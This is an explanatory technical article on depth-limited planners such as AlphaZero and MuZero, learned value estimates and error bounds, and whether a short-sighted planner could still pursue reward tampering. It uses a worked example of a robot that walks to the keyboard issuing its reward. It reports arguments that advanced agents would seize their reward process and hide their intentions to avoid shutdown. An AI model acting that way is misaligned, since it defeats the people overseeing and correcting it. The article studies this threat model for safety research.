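# Learned value functions and the limits of search depth: can a short-sighted planner pursue control of its reward?

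## What depth-limited planners, value estimates and reward tampering are

A depth-limited planner is a program that chooses actions by simulating their results a limited number of steps ahead. Where the simulation stops, the program scores the situation it has reached by estimating the value of everything that would follow. Chess programs worked like this for decades, with scoring rules that experts refined by hand. AlphaZero and MuZero, two systems from the AI laboratory DeepMind, instead use a neural network that learns to do the scoring.

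The design is relevant to a dispute in AI safety. Some researchers argue that a capable agent trained to obtain reward would take control of whatever process issues it. A planner that simulates only a few steps seems poorly equipped to do this, but how poorly depends on what its learned value estimate contains.

### Reward, return and value

AlphaZero and MuZero use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical feedback. The researcher Michael Cohen describes the set-up in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A program called the agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards. It learns how its actions lead to later rewards and chooses actions to get as much reward as it can.

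The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes. At each time step t, the agent observes a state s_t and picks an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward r_t. A state describes the agent's situation in enough detail that what happens next depends only on the state and the action. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

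Rewards arrive one at a time, and an action that pays now may cost a great deal later. What the agent's training maximizes is therefore the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones at a discount:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite, since a constant reward of c per step adds up to c/(1 − γ). Discounting isn't needed in games that are sure to end, and AlphaZero sets γ to 1.

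A value function gives the expected return from a state. The version in He and colleagues' definition takes the agent's behaviour as fixed:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, and the agent follows π ]

E stands for the average over whatever chance there is in the environment and in the policy. This is the on-policy value, the return to expect if the agent goes on behaving as it now does. The optimal value is the return to expect if the agent behaves in the best possible way from that state on:

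V^∗(s) = the maximum of V^π(s) over all policies π

Optimal value and on-policy value can differ greatly. A chess position with a forced win in thirty moves has the highest possible optimal value, but its on-policy value for a beginner who will not find the win may be no better than a draw's.

Any problem of interest has too many states to calculate either function exactly. Practical systems therefore use a value estimate, usually the output of a neural network that maps a state to a single number. Training adjusts the network so that its output moves closer to the returns the agent obtains or can expect to obtain. The estimate may be wrong, especially in states unlike those in the training data.

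Planning adds a world model, which the system uses to work out what its actions would lead to. The model can be a set of rules supplied by the designers or a predictor that the system learned. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) use "planning" to mean constructing imagined futures with either kind of model. With ten actions available at every step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five actions and ten billion sequences of ten, so a search has to stop somewhere. The search depth H is the number of steps that the planner explicitly simulates before it acts, and a state where the simulation stops is a leaf. In some of their experiments, Hamrick and colleagues stop the search at a chosen maximum depth and use the value estimate in place of simulating further.

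Search depth is easy to confuse with the objective horizon, which is how far into the future rewards count toward what the agent is trained to maximize. A planner that simulates five steps can have a discount factor that gives weight to rewards hundreds of steps away. People who call a system short-sighted may mean that its search is shallow or that its objective horizon is short, and much of the dispute depends on which they mean.

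### How AlphaZero and MuZero choose a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) presented AlphaZero, a single algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate copy trained for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. AlphaZero's neural network takes in a board position and produces two outputs. The part commonly called the policy network gives a probability for each possible move. The other part, the value network, gives a single number that estimates the expected outcome of the game, where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1.

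AlphaZero chooses a move using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined continuations from the current position, called the root. The search runs many short simulations. Each one starts at the root and plays imagined moves for both sides, following the tree's existing branches until it reaches a position not yet in the tree, called the leaf. The network evaluates the leaf, and the search adds it to the tree and includes its value in a running average for every move on the path to it. The next simulation then has slightly better averages to guide its moves.

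What steers each simulation is a rule for picking the next branch. In the form that MuZero inherited from AlphaZero, the search takes the action a that maximizes

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value found so far after taking action a in state s, and P(s, a) is the probability that the policy network gives that action. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried action a in state s, N(s) is the number that have tried any action there, and c is a weighting factor that stays close to 1.25 in searches of this size. An action that the policy network favours is tried early, before the search has any results for it. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks, and the choice comes to depend on the measured average of the leaf values.

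During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess. It then picked a move at random, with probability proportional to how many simulations had gone through it. In matches it played the most visited move. The search has no fixed H. The tree grows deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere. But each simulation adds at most one position, so the number of simulations limits the depth, and most lines stop long before the game would end. For those lines, AlphaZero relies entirely on the value network to estimate who will win. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, AlphaZero uses the actual result under the rules.

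Those rules are its world model, and the designers supplied them. AlphaZero draws on them to work out the position after each imagined move, to know which moves are legal, and to recognize the end of a game. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced two years later, has no rule book to search with. It learns a world model made of three connected functions:

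- a representation function, which turns the observations so far (board positions, or frames from a video game) into an internal state;
- a dynamics function, which takes an internal state and an imagined action and returns the next internal state together with a predicted reward;
- a prediction function, which gives move probabilities and a value for any internal state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

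Schrittwieser and colleagues train MuZero to predict rewards, values and move probabilities accurately, without requiring that the board can be reconstructed from its internal states. MuZero also handles rewards that arrive during play, such as points in a video game, whereas AlphaZero handles only a result at the end. MuZero scores a simulated path by adding the rewards predicted along it to the value estimate at its leaf, all suitably discounted. With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. With 50 simulations per move, it set what was then a record across 57 Atari video games.

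MuZero is the design more relevant to tampering. Cohen remarks in the Hear This Idea interview that nobody has a simulator of the real world to give a robot. An agent that plans in the real world will therefore have to learn at least part of its model, and the futures it imagines can contain only what that model has learned to predict.

### Reward tampering

In a working system, something has to produce the reward, a step that textbook diagrams leave out. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function is typically a program running on a nearby computer, with some mechanism that collects data about the state of the world for it. This whole chain, from sensors to program to the number that reaches the agent, is the reward channel. Because the channel is a physical part of the agent's world, the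 agent may be able to affect it.

Reward tampering occurs when an agent interferes with its reward channel instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Everitt and colleagues classify it by which part of the channel the agent interferes with. The agent may alter the reward function, for instance by rewriting its code, or feed false information to the unaltered function. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum. Another case involves a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain sequences of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set the score directly.

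Their definition excludes what they call gaming a reward function, where the reward channel works as built but rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a cleaning robot receives a point for every piece of litter it puts in a bin. It is gaming the reward function if it tips the bin out and collects the same litter again, and tampering if it edits the points counter. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats tampering as one kind of reward hacking, the wider term for exploiting loopholes in a reward. The paper distinguishes tampering from gaming for a practical reason, which is that a better-specified reward can fix gaming, while tampering calls for systems in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

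"Wireheading", an older name for reward tampering, comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves and neglected food. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave the example of an AI that plays a board game and tampers with the sensor counting its score, and suggested that the problem may grow more severe with agents that act over longer timescales.

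### The claim and the objection

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent that has to learn what its reward depends on would have an incentive to take over the process that provides that reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the agent would have reason to hide its intentions and gather power first, because people who discovered the tampering could shut it down.

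The objection is that real planners look only a few steps ahead. If a takeover needs thousands of steps and the planner searches only ten, no simulated path reaches the reward from the takeover, so nothing in the search offsets the drawbacks of the first steps. On this view, a designer could even make a planner safer by reducing its search depth.

The objection is sound for a planner that counts only the rewards inside its search. But AlphaZero and MuZero also add a value estimate at every leaf, which is supposed to cover the rest of the future. The remaining questions are whether a short search can act on the value of events far beyond its leaves, and whether that value would include the value of controlling the reward. The answers could well differ, because a value estimate might be accurate about the distant results of ordinary work but badly wrong about what follows when the agent seizes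 the computer that issues its reward.

### The robot and the keyboard

Small models of the choice to tamper with reward already exist. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, includes a grid world with one tile where an agent can modify its own sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest whole number the program can safely handle, about 10^16. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent's reward comes from an operator at a keyboard or from a camera, and taking over the keyboard or camera is the best plan if the agent correctly models where its reward comes from.

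This example has the same structure, with numbers small enough to check by hand. A robot earns a reward of 0.5 per step at its work station. The computer that issues the reward is 40 steps away, and the robot earns nothing while walking there. Once at the keyboard, it could give itself a reward of 1 per step forever. Nobody stops it on the way or takes the keyboard back afterwards. The discount factor is 0.99.

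If the robot works for ever, its return is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 0.5/0.01 = 50.

If the agent leaves the work station at once, it collects no reward for the 40 steps it takes to reach the keyboard. The return from the keyboard onward is 1/0.01 = 100, which is worth 0.99^40 × 100 = 66.9 at the work station after discounting over those 40 steps.

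## How a value estimate extends a short search

Leaving is worth 66.9 to the robot and staying is worth 50, so its best course is to walk to the keyboard. But simulating five steps cannot show the planner this, because every five-step plan ends at least 35 steps from the keyboard and the walk there earns no reward. Whether the robot leaves depends on how the planner scores the place where the simulation stops.

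### The H-step objective

Write V̂(s) for the value estimate at state s. A planner with search depth H gives a sequence of H actions the score

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) · r_(H−1) + γ^H · V̂(s_H)

The world model predicts the rewards and the final state s_H, and the planner averages over any random outcomes. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) uses this objective in a system called LOOP, which learns both the model and the value estimate. The planner searches for the action sequence with the highest score, takes only the first action, and plans again from the resulting state.

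Engineers call this procedure model predictive control, and they used it in chemical plants long before anyone combined it with a neural network. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that AlphaZero has much the same architecture. MuZero also scores a simulated path with this sum, except that H varies from path to path.

Two extreme cases show how the work divides between search and estimate. In the first, the estimate is exact. Optimal values satisfy Bellman's equation,

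V^∗(s) = the maximum over actions a of E[ r(s, a) + γV^∗(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state. The best return from here is the best available combination of one reward and the best return from the next state. A planner that has V^∗ at its leaves can therefore simulate a single step, take the action with the highest score, and behave optimally for ever. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, call such a one-step planner greedy. Substituting the equation into itself gives the same result for two steps, or for H. With exact values, a deeper search finds an equally good action at greater expense.

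In the second case there is no leaf value, which is the same as setting V̂ to zero everywhere. Two plans that collect the same rewards over H steps then tie, even if one ends just short of a large reward and the other just short of a large penalty. The planner can only take those later outcomes into account if H is increased, and the number of action sequences grows too fast for an exhaustive search to go far. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2019) describes a method whose computation grows with the number of distinct states within reach instead of the number of sequences. This greatly reduces the computation in a corridor, where most sequences lead to the same few places, but it helps less in a game like chess, where the number of reachable positions also grows very quickly.

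### The robot with a five-step search

Three of the plans open to the robot at H = 5 are enough to show the difference.

| Plan for the next five steps | Distance of the leaf from the keyboard | Score with no leaf value | Score with optimal leaf values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for all five | 40 steps | 2.45 | 66.07 |
| Work for one, then walk for four | 36 steps | 0.50 | 66.73 |
| Walk for all five | 35 steps | 0 | 66.90 |

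Without a leaf value, working scores 2.45 and walking scores 0. The robot works for a step, searches again from the same spot, gets the same scores, and never leaves. A search of 41 steps, just deep enough to include one reward from the keyboard, would not change this, because the robot would give up 41 steps of reward from working for a single reward of 1. The search has to include enough time at the keyboard to make up for the reward lost during the walk, which takes 108 steps. At that depth, leaving scores 33.12 and working scores 33.11.

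With optimal leaf values, a five-step search is enough. A state 35 steps from the keyboard is worth 0.99^35 × 100 = 70.34, which comes to 66.90 after discounting over the five steps that lead there. This is the highest score, so the robot takes a step toward the keyboard. Each later search gives the same result, and the robot reaches the keyboard after 40 steps, although only the last few searches extend that far.

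In this example, no simulated path leads from the robot's first steps to the keyboard, so the premise of the objection from search depth is true, yet its conclusion is false. But the example assumes that the robot has optimal values. A trained estimate often approximates on-policy values instead, and these may not include the keyboard's worth at all.

### How a small error becomes an endless delay

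Even with nearly optimal values, the robot's best plan beats working for one more step first by only 0.17, although leaving is worth 16.9 more than staying for good. The margin is small because the planner chooses one action at a time. One more step of work yields a reward of 0.5 but delays everything else by a step, which lowers its value of 66.9 by 1 per cent, or 0.67, for a net loss of 0.17.

Suppose the value estimate is 0.09 too low for the state 35 steps from the keyboard and 0.09 too high for the state 36 steps away. Discounting reduces each error to a little under 0.086, and together they are just enough to give "work once, then walk" the highest estimated return. The robot works for one step, which leaves it in the same state with the same estimates, so it makes the same decision again. It always plans to leave after one more step of work, so it works for ever and gets a return of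 50. Errors of about an eighth of one per cent in two values reduce its return by a quarter.

Much larger errors can be harmless if they are the same everywhere. An estimate that is always 10 too high adds the same amount to the score of every five-step plan, so the robot still chooses the same plan. Errors can change the choice only if they differ between competing leaves. A neural network may well make similar errors on similar states, which would protect the robot from this particular trap, but it isn't guaranteed to.

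Extra depth helps only modestly. At H = 1, opposite errors of 0.085 are enough to keep the robot at work, while at H = 40 the errors must reach 0.126. The trap disappears at this scale only at H = 41, when leaving now and leaving one step later both end at the keyboard and are affected by the same error in the estimate.

A little randomness in the robot's behaviour would also end the delay. If the robot happens to take one step toward the keyboard, turning back scores about 1.3 less than going on, and errors of 0.09 are too small to reverse that. The delay therefore depends on the planner making the same choice every time it is in the same state.

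Singh and Yee warn of a related problem with judging planners by their discounted return. If the only aim of a task is to reach a goal, a low discount factor can make going there worth nearly the same as never going. With γ at 0.983, for example, leaving is worth 29.63 to the robot and working for ever is worth 29.41. A robot that never reaches the keyboard therefore falls short of the optimum by less than 1 per cent. It rates as an excellent planner by the usual measure, even though it fails completely at what an observer might be watching for.

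### How much an error can cost

Singh and Yee put a limit on the damage that errors can do to a one-step planner. Suppose the estimate is within ε of V^∗ in every state. Their theorem is that the planner's return falls short of the optimum by at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

The proof starts from the state where the planner's shortfall is largest, L. The planner takes action b there, although action a is best, so it must have scored b at least as high as a. The estimate can be at most ε too low after a and ε too high after b, and both errors are discounted by γ, so b is worse than a by at most 2γε. The planner's shortfall from the next state is at most L, also discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

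A deeper search reduces ε before this argument begins. The right-hand side of Bellman's equation defines an operation on estimates called a backup, which replaces the estimate for each state with the best one-step reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If an estimate is within ε of V^∗ everywhere, one backup brings it within γε. An H-step search chooses the same first action as a one-step search whose leaf values have already been through H − 1 backups. The error at those leaves is at most γ^(H−1)ε, and putting this in place of ε in Singh and Yee's bound gives

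shortfall ≤ 2γ^H ε / (1 − γ)

for a planner that replans at every step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is 198 for a one-step search, 190 for five steps, 121 for fifty and 1.3 for five hundred. The first three are no help in the robot's world, where no return can exceed 100. A search has to be long compared with the objective horizon (about 100 steps at this discount factor) before depth alone makes up for a poor estimate.

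These worst cases can occur. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) restates the one-step bound and notes that it holds with equality for some problems, as though the planner lost ε at every step. The same paper warns that choosing the maximum can inadvertently exploit errors. A planner that compares many leaves will tend to pick one whose value is overestimated.

The delayed robot is a worst case at H = 5. The smallest ε that can keep it working is 0.0888, where the two plans tie. The bound is then 2 × 0.951 × 0.0888 / 0.01 = 16.9, exactly what the robot loses by working forever.

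A designer cannot measure the ε in the bound above without knowing V^∗, but can measure, at least in small problems, how much a backup changes the estimate, a quantity known as the Bellman error. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives a bound for a k-step search in those terms, 2γ^k ε/(1 − γ). It looks identical to the bound above, but ε there is the largest change between the last two rounds of backups, not the distance from V^∗. With γ = 0.99, the last change can be 1 while the estimate is still 99 away from the optimal value.

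### Planners that replan and planners that commit

Several papers print a much more favourable bound for deep search. In Theorem 1 of Sikchi and colleagues, the shortfall of an H-step planner is at most

2 / (1 − γ^H) × [ C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε_v ]

Here ε_v is the error of the value estimate, ε_p is the shortfall from failing to find the highest-scoring sequence, and C is the contribution of errors in the world model. With a perfect model and a perfect search, only 2γ^H ε_v/(1 − γ^H) remains. The denominator here is 1 − γ^H, whereas the bound for a replanning planner has 1 − γ. The two denominators are equal at H = 1, but 1 − γ^H quickly becomes larger as H increases.

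| Search depth H | Bound if the planner replans at every step | Bound if it carries out all H steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 |
| 5 | 190 | 38.8 |
| 50 | 121 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 0.013 |

*(γ = 0.99, value error of 1, perfect model.)*

The difference comes from the proof in the appendix, where Sikchi and colleagues compare the planner with an optimal agent over a block of H steps. Errors at the leaves can make the planner choose a block that is worse by at most 2γ^H ε_v. The planner then begins a new block, with a shortfall of at most L discounted by γ^H, so L ≤ 2γ^H ε_v + γ^H L. The algebra is right, but it assumes that the planner finishes each block. The appendix states that, to simplify the proof, the planner acts for H steps without replanning. However, LOOP plans at every step, as the main text describes it.

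The robot example shows that the assumption matters. With errors slightly above 0.0888, a five-step planner that replans after every step loses 16.9, while the formula with 1 − γ^H would limit the loss to 3.4. If the robot instead carries out the whole of the same plan, it works once, walks four steps and searches again from 36 steps away, where the errors are too small to turn it around, and it loses only 0.17. The plan and the estimates are the same in both cases, but replanning makes the robot repeat its mistake at every step.

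*Plan Online, Learn Offline* uses the same denominator, although its planner replans after every action, and *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) repeats LOOP's theorem. For planners that replan after every action, the form with 1 − γ is the safe one. Replanning still has a practical advantage over committing to a plan, because the planner can correct for chance events and for mistakes in its model. A bound that assumes a perfect model does not account for this advantage.

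### Model error against value error

The term C in LOOP's theorem is there because a long search relies on its world model for longer. Let ε_m be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any set of next states. After t simulated steps, the chance that the simulation has gone astray is at most t·ε_m. Adding up the effects on the rewards and on the leaf gives

C = ε_m · R_max · (γ + 2γ² + … + (H−1)γ^(H−1)) + ε_m · H · γ^H · V_max

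where R_max is the largest possible reward and V_max the largest value the estimate can give. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that depth is a trade. Compared with Singh and Yee's one-step planner, an H-step planner reduces the effect of value error by a factor of at least γ^(H−1) and takes on model error in return. They expect the trade to pay when data are scarce, because value estimates are then likely to be worse than models.

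The comparison favours the one-step planner by letting it use the true dynamics, so it has no model error. If both planners instead use the same imperfect model, then in the robot's world, where R_max is 1 and V_max is 100, the two parts of C add up to 9,900 · ε_m · (1 − γ^H). The factor 1 − γ^H cancels with the denominator in the theorem, so the model's contribution to the bound is the same at every depth. For a planner that carries out its whole plan, a deeper search can therefore only improve the guarantee.

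A planner that replans at every step still faces a trade-off in search depth. Its score for each action can be wrong by C + γ^H ε_v, so it can lose twice that amount per step, or 2(C + γ^H ε_v)/(1 − γ) in total. In the robot's world, this total falls with depth only if ε_v is greater than 9,900 times ε_m. If the model misplaces one outcome in a thousand, deeper search improves the worst case only when the value estimate can be off by more than 9.9; below that error, the shallowest search has the best guarantee.

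Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same general view from robotics, where the model is often deliberately simplified. For example, a model of an object being pushed across a table may leave out rolling and sliding. If the object does roll or slide, the controller keeps over-correcting and can push it off the edge, and simulating further ahead with the same model makes the error worse. But if the controller simulates only a few steps and uses a bad leaf value, it pursues nearby rewards and misses larger ones further off.

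Since the size of either error is rarely known, Bhardwaj and colleagues think it is impossible in practice to set H to its best value. They instead average the scores from every depth up to H, weighted by a parameter λ. At λ = 0 only the value estimate counts, and at λ = 1 only the full H-step score counts. They start with a high λ while the value estimate is still poor, and lower it as training improves the estimate. A mature system of this kind therefore relies more on its learned values and less on its simulation, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the objection from search depth.

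### Search as a step of Newton's method

The bounds so far suggest that a short search adds little to a poor estimate. Bertsekas gives a more optimistic account by applying Newton's method to Bellman's equation, where the unknown is the whole value function. Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solves the resulting linear equation. The solution becomes the next guess, and the error shrinks very fast once the guess is near the answer.

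The maximum over actions makes Bellman's equation nonlinear. Fixing each state's action to the one a one-step search would choose removes the maximum and makes the equation linear. The solution to this linear equation is the return those actions actually produce, and it is also the next iterate of Newton's method. A one-step planner's performance is therefore one Newton step closer to optimal than its starting estimate, provided that estimate was close enough for the method to converge. A search of ℓ steps first performs ℓ − 1 backups, then takes the Newton step from the improved estimate.

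Bertsekas illustrates this with problems in which a controller keeps a number x near zero. In a simple case, the controller adds u to x at each step, at a cost of x² + u², with no discounting. The lowest possible total cost is 1.618x². Suppose the leaf estimate is 3x², which is 85 per cent too high. A one-step search then gives a total cost of 1.667x², only 3 per cent above the minimum, and a two-step search gives 1.619x², less than 0.1 per cent above it. Even with no leaf estimate, a two-step search comes within about 3 per cent of the minimum.

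The robot's problem tolerates less error because its choices are discrete, so the equation has straight segments that meet at corners instead of a smooth curve. With a five-step search and leaf errors below 0.0888, the robot behaves perfectly. Slightly larger errors can put the estimate on the wrong side of a corner, and the Newton step then leads to the return from working for ever. Bertsekas also states that for problems with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, a long enough search is optimal whatever the leaf values are. With no leaf value, the robot needs a search of 108 steps.

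Bertsekas draws a strong conclusion from the Newton account: a system's performance depends mainly on the search it does as it acts, more than on its earlier training. His evidence is that AlphaZero plays much better with search than its trained network does alone. Likewise, TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, became much stronger when it simulated games from the current position before choosing a move.

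These comparisons show that search adds a great deal to a good estimate, but ranking the two would also require testing the same search with a poor estimate. Search plausibly matters more than the estimate where the benefits of good moves appear within the search, or where the search is very long, as Bertsekas says AlphaZero's is. That ranking fails where the decisive event lies far outside the search. For example, the robot gets 50 from a flawless five-step search with no leaf value, but 66.9 from a one-step search with optimal values.

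## How distant outcomes enter a learned value estimate

If the robot's search uses optimal values at its leaves, the robot walks to the keyboard even when it searches only one step ahead. Nobody can supply those values in advance, so the robot has to learn them from experience. Training sets a target number for each state in the data and moves the estimate for that state toward it. The choice of target determines how a reward 40 steps away comes to affect the estimate at the work station, and whether the estimate approaches the optimal value or only the value of the robot's current behavior.

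### Training on final outcomes

AlphaZero uses the most direct target, which is the actual result. It plays a game against itself and uses the result z (−1, 0 or +1) as the value target for the positions that led there. Silver and colleagues train the network to minimize

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is smallest when the value output v equals the game's result. The second draws the network's move probabilities p toward π, the move probabilities that the search produced. The third penalizes large network weights θ, and c sets the strength of that penalty. The formula does not reward captures, a strong pawn structure or any other intermediate achievement.

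With this target, a single game is enough to link the opening position to the outcome, however long the game, because every position gets its target from the final result. The drawback is that these targets are noisy. Suppose AlphaZero wins 60 per cent of its games from some position and loses the rest, so that the correct value is 0.2. Each game supplies either +1 or −1, and about 9,600 games from that position are needed to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.01. Hardly any position recurs that often, so the network has to pool results from similar positions.

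Even AlphaZero does not always train on the outcomes of games played to the end. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a training run in which AlphaZero had to play only a fifth of its games to the end. It could resign the others once its own value estimate put its expected score at 5 per cent or less. The result of a resigned game therefore depends partly on the value estimate, which is then trained on that result.

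### Training on later estimates

Waiting for the end is impractical in many tasks. An Atari game can last 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames, and the robot's job never ends at all. Bootstrapping gets around this by using the estimate for a later state in place of the rewards that have yet to arrive. Its simplest form is one-step temporal-difference learning. After the agent moves from state s to s′ and receives reward r, the update is

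V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + α[ r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s) ]

The training target is r + γV̂(s′), and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward it. Suppose the robot correctly estimates the keyboard's value at 100 and estimates the state one step away at 0. When it takes that step, the target is 0.99 × 100 = 99, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 0 to 9.9. Repeated visits bring the estimate close to 99. The state two steps away gets an accurate target only after that.

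MuZero's target uses n real rewards before it switches to an estimate. In the notation used so far, it is

z_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + … + γ^(n−1) · r_(t+n−1) + γ^n · ν_(t+n)

where ν_(t+n) is the value that MuZero's search found when the agent reached the state n steps later. One-step temporal-difference learning has the same form with n = 1 and the plain estimate V̂ in place of ν. If n reaches the end of the game, no estimate is left in the formula and the target is the final outcome. Schrittwieser and colleagues use both versions:

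| Setting in MuZero | Chess, shogi and Go | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Real steps in the value target (n) | All, to the end of the game | 10 |
| Discount factor | 1 | 0.997 |
| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Steps for which training unrolls the model | 5 | 5 |

Ten steps is a small part of an Atari game. With a discount of 0.997 per step, a constant stream of rewards gets only 3 per cent of its value from the ten real steps (1 − 0.997^10 ≈ 0.03), and the other 97 per cent comes from the estimate ν. Most of what MuZero learns about the long-term future of an Atari game therefore reaches the early states through a chain of estimates.

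The unroll length in the last row sets how many steps the model imagines during training. Training starts from a recorded state and feeds the model the five actions the agent took next. At each imagined step, it compares the model's predicted reward, value and move probabilities with their targets. This trains the value estimate on the internal states that the dynamics function produces, which are the kind it has to score when a search stops. The unroll length doesn't limit how far ahead those values extend, because the state five steps into the unroll has its own value target, built from the ten real rewards after that point and a further estimate.

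A variant called MuZero Reanalyze also updates the training targets for old recordings. It reruns the search with the latest network to get new targets for the move probabilities, and it computes new value targets from five real rewards and a recent copy of the value network. If the agent has just learned that a state is valuable, training on older recordings that pass through it can spread that information without the agent going there again.

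### How repeated short searches add up

If training uses search results as targets, the value estimate can come to reflect outcomes far beyond the depth of any one search. Suppose each round of training replaces the estimate for every state with the best score that an H-step search finds from that state. In the second round, the search scores its leaves with the new estimate, which already accounts for the best H steps beyond each leaf. The result equals that of a single 2H-step search that scores its leaves with the initial estimate. After k rounds, the estimate equals the result of a kH-step search.

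Suppose the robot's estimate for the keyboard is already 100, and its estimates for the other states reflect only that it can walk back to work from them. One round of five-step searches gives the state 5 steps from the keyboard its correct value of 95.1. The second round reaches the state 10 steps away, worth 90.4, and the seventh reaches the state 35 steps away, worth 70.3. The eighth round reaches the work station and raises its estimate from 50 to 66.9. The robot would already leave after the seventh round, because the search it runs as it acts covers the remaining five steps.

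The keyboard's value need not be known at the start either. If every estimate begins at zero, 21 rounds of training followed by one five-step search are equivalent to a search of 110 steps, and a search of 108 steps is enough to make leaving the better choice. With two actions per step, a five-step search compares 32 action sequences, while an exhaustive search of 110 steps would compare about 10^33.

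The argument requires training to cover the states in between. A five-step search can skip over a few that training missed, but if the robot has no data on five or more in a row, the value can't spread back past that gap. The argument also assumes that the world model is correct and that the network can store each round's results without disturbing the others. The count of eight depends on updating all states together. If training worked backward from the keyboard, one pass would be enough.

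MuZero differs from this idealized procedure in two ways. Its search value is an average over all simulations, including exploratory ones that went badly, so it is usually lower than the score of the best line. Its target also includes ten steps the agent actually took before the search begins. With a five-step search, the keyboard's value could move back 15 steps in a round, but only if the robot was walking toward the keyboard during those ten steps.

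In AlphaZero, search affects the value estimate indirectly. It selects better moves than the network would alone, which changes the results of the games, and those results train the value network. The search probabilities also train the policy network, so later searches start with better suggestions. Every 1,000 training steps, the training process that McGrath and colleagues describe replaces the network that generates the games.

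Hamrick and colleagues measured how much search contributes to learning in MuZero by removing parts of the search in eight tasks, including Atari games, Go and simulated control problems. They scored performance on a scale where a randomly initialized policy gets 0 per cent and full MuZero gets 100 per cent. A version with only one step of lookahead had a median score of 46.7 per cent. Adding deeper search only to compute the learning targets raised this to 68.5 per cent, and adding it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7 per cent. Neither of these deeper-search versions used search in the final test, so the networks had retained the gains from better targets in the first case and better experience in the second.

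A planner can also learn from many very small searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with six simulations per move, too few to try all eight possible actions. It still learned an effective policy, although larger searches during training produced much higher scores.

### On-policy values and half-finished plans

The eight-round calculation takes the best plan at every state, so it moves the estimate toward optimal value. Training on outcomes moves it toward on-policy value instead, because each final result or sequence of real rewards reflects whatever the agent did afterwards, good or bad, and the estimate learns the average of these targets. Learning on-policy value creates the main obstacle to a long plan.

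Suppose the robot always goes back to work, wherever it is, and has learned the exact value of doing so. A five-step search considers walking toward the keyboard. The leaf is five steps from the work station, and the robot's habit from there is to walk five steps back and then work for ever, which is worth 0.99^5 × 50 = 47.5. Discounted over the five steps of the outward walk, the plan scores

0.99^10 × 50 = 45.2

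Working scores 50, so the search rejects the walk. The estimated value of being five steps down the corridor is correct for a robot that will turn round. A half-finished plan gets a high estimate only if the current policy would finish it, and the robot hasn't learned to do that yet.

Walking further lowers the score because each step out adds a step back. A 39-step search, with its leaf right next to the keyboard, gives the walk a score of 22.8. If the robot habitually returns to work even from the keyboard, its search has to cover 137 steps before leaving scores higher than staying at work, compared with 108 steps when there is no leaf value. The on-policy estimate includes the full value of the work the robot could do after the search ends, but no value for staying at the keyboard.

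A rare success also changes little at the start of the plan. If the robot goes to the keyboard and stays there in one of every 1,000 episodes, the average return from the work station rises from 50 to about 50.02. The effect is far larger near the end of the plan. One step from the keyboard, going back to work is worth 33.8 and continuing is worth 99. If the robot continues half the time it gets that far, the on-policy value there is 66.4.

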